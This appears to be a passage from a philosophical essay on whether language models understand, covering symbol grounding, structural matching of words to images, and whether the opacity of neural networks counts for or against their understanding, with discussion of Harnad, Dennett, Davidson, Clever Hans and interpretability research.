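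Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither a body nor a camera for its states to refer to things, and that having them would not be enough. In a later summary, they give the example of a language model that only translates spoken commands into instructions for a separate robot controller. The model's states don't come to refer to anything new just because the robot moves. They consider newer robot models more interesting, because training can preserve internal states that help these models act successfully.

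They don't claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind. They also suggest that the states may be about features of the world that don't match any human concept, so a state could be grounded and still be opaque.

### Borrowing meaning from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use text to which people have already given meaning.

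The argument uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. A person with a question can reach an answer by reading and interpreting what others have written. The person also has an arrow for experience, which leads straight to the world. A language model has no such arrow. Its route goes from the question to a prompt, through the trained weights to a string of text, and then to a human reader who interprets the text.

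They also define when a model's answer is acceptable. If h is a person's situation when asking a question, the condition is

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The condition is that every statement in the model's answer must be one that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. Suppose the texts support the statements that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is made of iron. An answer that gives only the tower's location as Paris meets the condition, but an answer that describes it as made of iron and located in Berlin does not.

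This condition measures agreement with a chosen set of texts and doesn't test for grounding. Floridi and colleagues note that a company's customer-service chatbot fails it when it correctly answers a question about programming, because the company's documents don't cover the subject. Their conclusion about grounding depends on the missing arrow, and the mathematics can't show that it is missing. They left the arrow out because they already believed that models have no experience of the world, and this belief needs its own defence.

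Their defence is that a model learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital. They accept that a model's internal states may track facts about the world, but think this tracking derives from the people who wrote the text. They say much the same about robots and models with cameras, because these process digital representations of the world instead of experiencing it.

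The last step may apply equally to humans, whose brains, like frogs' brains, receive only nerve signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is a richer contact with the world that includes experience. If conscious experience is what matters, their disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is largely about consciousness, but a better robot might achieve grounding if richness matters. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether a future machine could do so through sensors and movement.

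### Harnad's answer to language models

Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, agrees with Floridi and colleagues that language models are ungrounded, but says the models are "cheating" rather than getting around the grounding problem. Harnad thinks Turing, who proposed conversation as a test for machines, didn't allow for a machine with access to nearly everything people have written. He compares such a machine to a student with crib notes.

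Harnad thinks people can talk about some things without having encountered them. A beginner can't learn either word from a dictionary that defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", but anyone who already knows one can learn the other. By tracing such loops through whole dictionaries, he and others found that about 1,000 words can be enough to define all the rest. Children tend to learn these words early. A person has to learn roughly that many through direct experience, by trying things and finding out what happens, and can learn the rest from descriptions.

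This gives Harnad a reply to the uranium example. A person who has only read about uranium has still handled metal, felt heat and been ill, and can build on those experiences. Another correspondent compared language models to blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what others tell them. Harnad gives the same answer, that blind people connect what they hear to their own experience of touch and sound, while a language model has no such experience to start from.

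In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad describes a language model as a "super-dictionary" that can extend a definition for as long as a reader needs. Like an ordinary dictionary, it can teach what a zebra is to someone who understands the words in the definition, without understanding anything itself.

Harnad differs from Floridi and colleagues most clearly about robots. He says their arrow for experience leaves out what matters most, the ability to do things with the objects that words refer to. He would accept that a robot's words are grounded if its abilities in the world and its conversation were indistinguishable from a person's. His own theory doesn't obviously require such a high standard. If 1,000 grounded words are enough to define the others, a robot that could reliably recognise and use the right 1,000 kinds of thing should have most of what it needs, even if it was much clumsier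 than a person.

### Matching words to pictures by their structure

A different answer is that text contains enough structure to show what words refer to, even for a system that starts with no grounded words. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that networks trained separately on text, images and sound arrange things in similar ways, and that human brains do too. They think this similarity helps solve the symbol grounding problem and undermines the octopus argument.

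A small example shows how the arrangement could reveal what words refer to. Suppose a network trained on text gives these similarities between three words:

- cat and dog: 0.8
- dog and truck: 0.2
- cat and truck: 0.1

A second network, trained only on images, gives these similarities between three unlabelled groups of pictures:

- A and C: 0.7
- A and B: 0.2
- B and C: 0.1

Group B is unlike the other two groups, just as "truck" is unlike "dog" and "cat", so B should be the trucks. Group A is slightly closer to B than C is, and "dog" is slightly closer to "truck" than "cat" is, so A should be the dogs and C the cats. This matching doesn't require showing either network a picture with its name.

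Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried this with real models, some trained on images and others on text. With ten kinds of object, the names can be paired with the groups in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. In a small test, the researchers checked every pairing and chose the one that made the two sets of similarities agree most closely. At best, this matched all ten correctly. They then used a faster method to label a standard collection of photographs and got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

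A system that already knows some words can match new ones with images more accurately. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a simulation of early word learning by Aho and colleagues, in which a program had to match two new words with two new images. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right about 80% of the time when it already knew 21 words and about 90% when it knew 83. This fits Harnad's view that a modest number of grounded words can support many others, although in the simulation the support came from similarities instead of definitions.

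These results show that text carries a surprising amount of information about how things look, but not that a text-only model's words refer to anything, because a separate program did the matching and the text model never received the pictures. The images also came from people's cameras, so Floridi and colleagues would say the researchers matched one set of representations to another.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally to relying on structure, because matching structures are too easy to find. If six colours were evenly spaced around a circle, and their similarity depended only on distance, moving every name one place around the circle would give each colour a new name but leave all the similarities the same. The names could go in six positions, plus six more in mirror image, so the similarities would fit 12 different assignments of names to colours. Real colours are less evenly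 spaced, which rules out many of these, but a match would still not explain why "red" is about red things and not just arranged like them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think structure can contribute to reference only in combination with the right causes and history.

Ramidi and Scharp give an example that supports this, although they use it to reject the idea that the shared arrangement reveals the fundamental nature of reality. The word "dragon" has almost the same place among other words in English and Portuguese. It is close to words for serpents and monsters in both languages, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. The structures match very well, although there are no dragons for the words to refer to.

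### Reference as a profile

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) thinks that all sides rely too much on the picture of a word hooked to an object. No one can look inside another person's head to find the hook. People judge whether a speaker is talking about Paris by how the speaker uses the word, such as whether the speaker can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and draw sensible conclusions. Rhee therefore describes reference as a profile, which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings and social habits that together direct a conversation towards one thing.

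A language model has no perceptions or memories of visiting Paris, but it can learn many descriptions and distinctions from text. Rhee argues that training turns these into stable patterns of numbers, such as features for particular people and places, that affect what the model writes. He concludes that language models may have a limited form of reference that comes from human language and differs from human reference.

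Profiles also suggest that grounding comes in degrees. A resident of Paris has a fuller profile of the city than someone who has read one guidebook, but both can talk about it. It is easier to describe what a language model has and lacks in these terms than with a simple yes or no. But this doesn't settle Harnad's question, because he thinks one part of the profile, direct contact with at least some things, has to come first. A person with a very thin profile of Paris still has a full profile of cups and chairs, which includes direct contact with them.

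### Arithmetic and board games

These disputes matter less for some rules than for others. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the meaning of words such as "and" and "or" may lie entirely in their relations to other symbols. The same may be true of arithmetic, where such relations can determine much more of a symbol's meaning than they do for colour words.

In addition modulo 113, doubling every number in the table turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. Multiplying every number by any other value from 1 to 112 also works, so the addition table alone fits 112 different readings of its labels. If the same labels also have to work for multiplication, only the ordinary reading fits. Doubling, for example, turns 3 × 4 = 12 into 6 × 8 = 24, which is false because 6 × 8 is 48. The label "1" has to stand for a number that leaves every other number unchanged in multiplication, and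 only 1 does that. "2" then has to stand for 1 + 1, "3" for 2 + 1, and so on.

Together, the two tables determine what every label stands for, without sensory input or physical objects. A system could also understand why carrying works, because the reason, that ten ones make one ten, is another relation between numbers. Understanding a rule of pure arithmetic therefore probably does not require grounding. But a system that knew only these relations would still lack something most people learn first, that they can use 3 + 4 = 7 to work out how many apples they will have. Applying arithmetic to objects requires connecting numbers to them.

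Harnad might not fully agree. He describes mathematics as a purely syntactic part of language and says that calculating requires no understanding of the symbols. But he also distinguishes handling symbols from grasping their intended interpretation. This distinction is a reason to deny that a calculator understands sums, though it doesn't show that the calculator lacks contact with physical objects in a way that matters, since nobody has ever seen or touched the number 7.

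Board games are similar. *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem* explains that a chess position can be written as a string of words, one for each square, and the rules as ways of changing the string. For example, if a white pawn is one square from the far end and the next square is empty, the player can change the word for the pawn's square to "blank" and the word for the next square to "queen". Two people can play a whole game without pieces by calling out moves. Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves, could therefore represent everything the rules of Othello are about without receiving a picture of a board.

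Such a model might still not understand what a game is, or why anyone would want to win one. Games and winning involve people and what they care about, so they raise the question of grounding again. So does a rule such as "ripe apples are softer than unripe ones", which is about fruit and how it feels. Harnad would say that a model trained only on text can repeat this rule but not understand it, while Rhee would credit it with a limited grasp of what the words refer to.

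Grounding isn't enough for understanding either. Someone could give MENACE a camera to recognise the marks on a sheet of paper and a mechanical arm to draw its own. Its beads would then be connected to real games of noughts and crosses, but it would still choose its moves using a separate box for each board position.

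## Whether opacity counts for or against understanding

Nobody can fully explain a large neural network. Some people take this as a reason to deny that the network understands anything, while others suspect that it may be more than a program. Philosophers have also proposed subtler links between how an observer can interpret a system and whether the system has thoughts. These arguments need separate treatment because some are about the machine and others are about the people observing it.

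### Nobody can say how it works

The simplest argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can explain how the machine reaches its answers.
2. If nobody can explain how something reaches its answers, it does not understand them.
3. Therefore, the machine does not understand its answers.

The second premise would rule out understanding in people too. Aristotle understood logic well enough to found it as a subject, although he thought the brain's job was to cool the blood. Neuroscientists know far more today, but they still can't explain how a brain follows a proof.

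The second premise also makes a machine's understanding depend on other people's research. Nobody could explain the network that adds modulo 113 until Nanda and colleagues worked out how it uses circles to add. On that premise, the network could not have understood addition before their work but might have understood it afterwards, even though its weights had not changed.

A more careful critic might say that, beyond failing to explain the machine, people cannot see how any mechanism could produce understanding. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made a similar point about perception in the early 18th century, imagining a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill so that a visitor could walk inside. The visitor would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain wouldn't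 find an explanation either, and would see at best squirts of chemicals between neurons. Leibniz could accept this, because he denied that any mechanism explains perception. Someone who thinks that brains understand things can't use his argument against machines alone.

A visitor to the mill can see every part but not how the parts could add up to a thought. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar situation in research on neural networks. Researchers can measure every number in a network exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly, but this doesn't tell them how the whole network works. Failing to see how parts could produce understanding is weak evidence that they don't. The Churchlands made this objection to the Chinese Room, which they thought exploits people's ignorance of how minds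 work.

### Perhaps it is more than a program

Searle unintentionally provided material for an opposing argument. Some of his critics conceded that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and proposed putting it in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. He doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and that some of those he hands out move the legs, and he still understands none of the symbols.

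Other critics combined several replies. They imagined a robot whose computer simulates every synapse in a human brain and whose behaviour is just like a person's. Searle agreed that people who knew nothing more about this robot would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. But he said they would stop doing so if they could account for its behaviour without one, especially if they knew that it ran a formal program. This suggests an argument about trained networks:

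1. People should withdraw talk of a mind from a machine that behaves like a person if they can explain its behaviour without such talk.
2. Nobody can explain a large trained network's behaviour in this way.
3. Therefore, this reason for withdrawing talk of a mind does not apply to a trained network that behaves like a person.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how much explanation Searle's remark requires. If it requires a detailed account of how the program produces its replies, people do not have one for a large language model. But it may only require knowing that the program follows a formal procedure, and people already know that a language model multiplies and adds numbers, which a person could do with a pencil given enough time.

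Searle had the less demanding requirement in mind. He wrote that people would stop assuming the machine had a mind as soon as they knew that a formal program produced its behaviour and that its physical make-up didn't matter. On his view, opacity therefore makes no difference. But then his remark gives no new reason to deny that machines have minds, because someone who thinks the right program is enough for understanding won't change their view on learning that a program is running. Searle has to rely on his earlier argument that form is not sufficient for content.

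The more demanding requirement has a different problem, because people can often explain what something does without mentioning everything that is there. One could explain the position of every car in a traffic jam by describing when each driver braked, without mentioning the jam, but the jam would still exist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied Searle's reasoning to the brain, which works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that have no meaning in themselves. If an explanation in those terms were enough to rule out a mind, a complete neuroscience would show that people don't have minds.

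An explanation of a thing's behavior counts against its having a mind only if the explanation competes with the claim that the thing has one. A child who finds out that a ventriloquist is doing the dummy's voice has good reason to stop thinking that the dummy can talk. The finding that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board explains the network's moves, but it also supports the claim that the network represents something.

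Opacity can leave people without a competing explanation, but it doesn't show that none exists or that the machine is more than a program. Quinlan's chess decision tree baffled a master, even though it was a flowchart with 177 nodes.

### Beliefs as a way of predicting

People often talk about a machine's beliefs because they have no better way to predict it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

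- The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.
- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player may expect a computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would cost the computer a rook.

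A large neural network is a natural candidate for the intentional stance. Its makers can't use billions of weights to predict its next reply in their heads, and nobody designed the rule it learned. This suggests the following argument:

1. Some machines are too complex for people to predict from their workings.
2. People can predict these machines by treating them as having beliefs and desires.
3. If people cannot do without a description when making predictions, the description is true.
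4. Therefore, these machines have beliefs and desires.

Under the third premise, whether something has beliefs depends on the observer. A householder might need to say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, but an engineer wouldn't. Dennett considered this objection and agreed that the same object shouldn't count as a believer for one observer and not for a smarter one. He answered that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

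He illustrated this with Martians who know so much physics that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a real pattern.

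In another example, a woman on the telephone asks the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine on the way. An ordinary person can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a junction and avoids a collision.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. His imagined Martians can predict human behaviour from physics alone, so they don't need the stance, but people still have beliefs. Whether a system is opaque therefore doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. An engineer might understand a machine completely and still find that it has beliefs. A thunderstorm is too complex for anyone to predict exactly, but attributing beliefs and desires to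 it does little to help predict it.

Critics can still doubt that a chatbot has beliefs, even if attributing beliefs to it successfully predicts its replies. Sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works because it captures a real pattern in how the stars appear to move, but there is no sphere. Talk of a chatbot's beliefs may similarly capture a pattern in its replies without describing what produces them.

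In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are also abstract. A centre of gravity is real because it is useful to science, even though nobody will find one by cutting an object open. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, is just as well defined but has no scientific use. If he is right, a critic who looks for a belief in one particular set of weights may be looking for the wrong sort of thing.

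He also thought that reliable prediction strictly limits what can be inside a believer. A simple thermostat's states are hardly about temperature, because the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to one. Suppose engineers give it a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geographical information to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. It would need a much more complicated interior and be harder to put to any other use, so its states would be more definitely about heat. People can investigate how rich a machine's connections to the world are in this sense, whether or not they need to talk about its beliefs.

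Language models also behave in ways that are hard to interpret from the intentional stance. GPT-4o, for example, broke a rhyme scheme that it had just explained correctly. A rational agent that wanted to complete the poem wouldn't do that. Dennett held that when people are irrational enough, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and he could say the same of the model.

### Thoughts that nobody could interpret

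Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, also connected thought with interpretation. He imagined someone trying to learn an unknown language without a dictionary or translator. The interpreter notes which sentences people accept and in what circumstances, and assumes that most of their beliefs are true and consistent. A sentence they accept when it rains and reject when it's dry probably means that it is raining. Without some such assumption, the interpreter couldn't get started, because a strange remark could always express a false belief about almost anything.

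Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what people mean and believe. Someone might try to use this view against opaque machines:

1. Something has thoughts only if an interpreter with enough evidence could work out what they are.
2. Nobody can work out what the machine thinks.
3. Therefore, the machine has no thoughts.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about what an interpreter could do with all the evidence and the second is about what people can do now. A language spoken on an island that no outsider has visited is still meaningful. On Davidson's view, opacity would count against a machine only if no possible interpreter could interpret it, however much time and evidence they had.

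The argument also rests on a confusion between not knowing how a system works internally and not knowing what it means or thinks. Davidson's interpreter needs to know what people say and what is going on around them, not how their neurons work. A language model can be easy to talk to even if its weights are baffling. Anyone can count the beads in MENACE, but an interpreter could say almost nothing about its thoughts.

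Being easy to interpret isn't enough for thought either. Swampman would be as easy to interpret as Davidson was, but Davidson denied that its words meant anything, because it lacked the right history. A model trained only on text raises a similar difficulty. Its sentences look like English, but an interpreter could not watch what the model responds to in its surroundings to check that it uses the words with their English meanings.

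Some machines might be opaque in principle, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that their kind of interpretability research would be hopeless without it. A network that generalises has found some regularity in its data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. But they acknowledge that a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original, so no person may be able to follow even a short description. Their conjecture is also about a network's mechanisms, whereas Davidson was concerned with thoughts.

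Thomas Nagel held that thought can extend beyond what people are able to grasp. Suppose that everyone except one physicist had a permanent mental age of nine. The physicist would still have thoughts about relativity, even though nobody else could work out what they were. A defender of Davidson could reply that another physicist could interpret them, since the interpreter only has to be possible. That reply saves the first premise, but it also means that people's permanent failure to interpret a machine wouldn't show that it has no thoughts, because another machine might be able to interpret it.

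### Clever Hans

In the early 20th century, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. If someone asked for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof 14 times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with blinkers on and off, and with different questioners, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans had an impressive ability to read people's tiny, unintentional movements, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

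Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses the horse in an argument about language models. His target is a 2023 study in which researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 new problems in mathematics, coding, law and other subjects, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They drew on the kinds of test that psychologists use for people and animals. The argument is roughly this:

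1. Something can behave as if it understands without understanding.
2. Children and crows are known to resemble adult humans in relevant ways, which makes understanding a better explanation of their behaviour than mimicry.
3. Language models lack this resemblance, and they have trained on huge amounts of human writing.
4. Therefore, intelligent-looking behaviour alone does not entitle people to say that a language model understands.

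For children and crows, the evidence of resemblance comes from evolution and studies of the brain. Grzankowski doesn't think a machine must be made of the same material as a brain to be intelligent. He allows that language models may have an alien kind of intelligence, but says tests designed for humans and animals can't establish this by themselves.

Searle gave a similar reason for crediting dogs and apes with minds. People can't make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and they can see that the animals have eyes, noses and skin like their own. But shared biology can't be the only basis for such a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people would have to judge a visiting alien by its behaviour, and might do the same with a robot. Few people would insist on examining an alien's brain first if it had learned to hold a conversation.

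The third premise is more convincing about training than about biology. A language model has read countless conversations about hamburgers, so mimicry is a definite alternative to the hypothesis that it understands them. That alternative doesn't apply to the visiting aliens unless they have spent years studying human broadcasts. The worry about mimicry is also weaker when a machine does something nobody has written down, such as proving a new theorem, because it can't have copied the answer. Grzankowski would still want to know whether the meaning of the machine's symbols affects what it does with them, which new answers alone don't show.

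He therefore recommends looking inside, and gives an example unfavorable to the machine. Researchers gave a small version of GPT-2 an unfinished sentence, which says that John and Mary went shopping and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, but stops before the recipient's name. The network supplied "Mary", and the researchers traced this answer to a three-step mechanism: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur more than once, and output the one left. A person might use the fact that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves, whereas the network seems only to have selected the name that wasn't repeated.

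By contrast, Grzankowski thinks Othello-GPT shows a real spark of intelligence if it uses its internal board because of what the board represents. He takes this standard from Dretske and says he can't give a complete definition of intelligence. Looking inside a model is useful only to someone who has some idea of what to look for, so his method can't avoid the disputes about meaning and understanding.

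Behavioural tests could also reveal more in his example than his conclusion suggests. A researcher who suspected that the network used the three-step method could add a second "Mary" to the sentence: "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary sat down and John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now occur twice, so the method as described leaves no name to output, but anyone who knows English can tell who gets the milk. Hans's investigators also exposed him by changing the test, without examining his brain. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms misleading. Unusual successes and failures suggest which mechanism to look for, and researchers test a proposed mechanism by changing it and observing what the network does.

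Block's lookup table illustrates a limit of behavioural tests. For any finite set of tests, some table could pass them all, and a real machine might contain shortcuts that the testers haven't thought of. Grzankowski describes two programs that both refuse mortgages to every Hispanic American applicant. One relies on a bizarre and irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly, while the other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it against them. He thinks a bank should shut both down but that only the second is carrying out racism, a difference that their decisions on those applicants wouldn't reveal.

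### A double standard?

People who demand that a machine explain its workings seldom demand the same of a judge or a bank manager. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this difference holds machines to an unrealistically high standard. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and only then search for a precedent to justify it. A bank manager's first impression of an applicant's clothes may influence a loan decision without the manager realising it.

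Zerilli and colleagues use Dennett's stances to describe the reasons people normally give. Saying that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house is a good explanation, while a list of her brain states would be useless to almost everyone. They think explanations of automated decisions should usually be of the same practical kind, and they criticise a 2018 House of Lords committee for suggesting that some uses of neural networks should wait until the networks can produce full explanations of their decisions.

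Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill attacks the second premise. Human brains are opaque, but their opacity is stable and similar from person to person, and people have long experience of how human decisions go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A machine may develop a new kind of prejudice that is hidden in a new way, unlike the familiar prejudices an official may have. Two decision-makers can therefore be equally opaque but not equally safe to rely on. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a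 double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

The double standard may partly come from a mistaken belief that we understand how other people make decisions. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this belief makes people worry less about human opacity. It would explain why people feel they know how a doctor reached a diagnosis when the doctor hasn't told them. This explanation doesn't undermine Hill's reply, because human decisions could be more predictable than a machine's even if people understand them less well than they think.

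The dispute is about which decisions to trust, but it is also a double standard to say that opaque machines can't understand while accepting that people with opaque brains can. The difference in predictability doesn't justify this, since an erratic mathematician may still understand mathematics.

There is a case for asking for more evidence of understanding from a machine than from a pupil, because a machine that gives a good explanation may still fail in ways that no pupil would. This justifies different tests, but not a permanently higher standard, because researchers can rely more on a model's behaviour as they learn how that kind of model fails.

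### If someone explained the machine tomorrow

If someone published a complete and readable explanation of a machine tomorrow, without changing the machine, the explanation couldn't affect whether the machine understood anything today. It could only change what people are entitled to say about the machine's understanding.

| Argument from opacity | What the explanation would change | What opacity bears on |
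|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain it, so it does not understand | The observers' ignorance would end | Neither the machine's understanding nor what people may say about it |
| Nobody can explain it, so it may be more than a program | People might find an explanation that competes with a mind, or one that supports it | What people may say |
| People can predict it only by ascribing beliefs, so it has them | People might no longer need to talk of beliefs, but any pattern in its behaviour would remain | How people predict it |
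| Nobody can interpret it, so it has no thoughts | People might interpret it more easily, but a possible interpreter could have done so already | What the machine is, but only if no possible interpreter could succeed |
| Its behaviour could be mimicry, so people can't yet say that it understands | People would have better evidence for or against mimicry | What people may say |

Davidson's view is the only one of these on which opacity could count against the machine itself, and nobody has shown that any trained network is impossible to interpret. The argument from Clever Hans is a reason to withhold judgment, and so not to deny understanding either. Before investigators tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, nobody who had only watched him answer correctly was entitled to say whether he was multiplying or doing something else.
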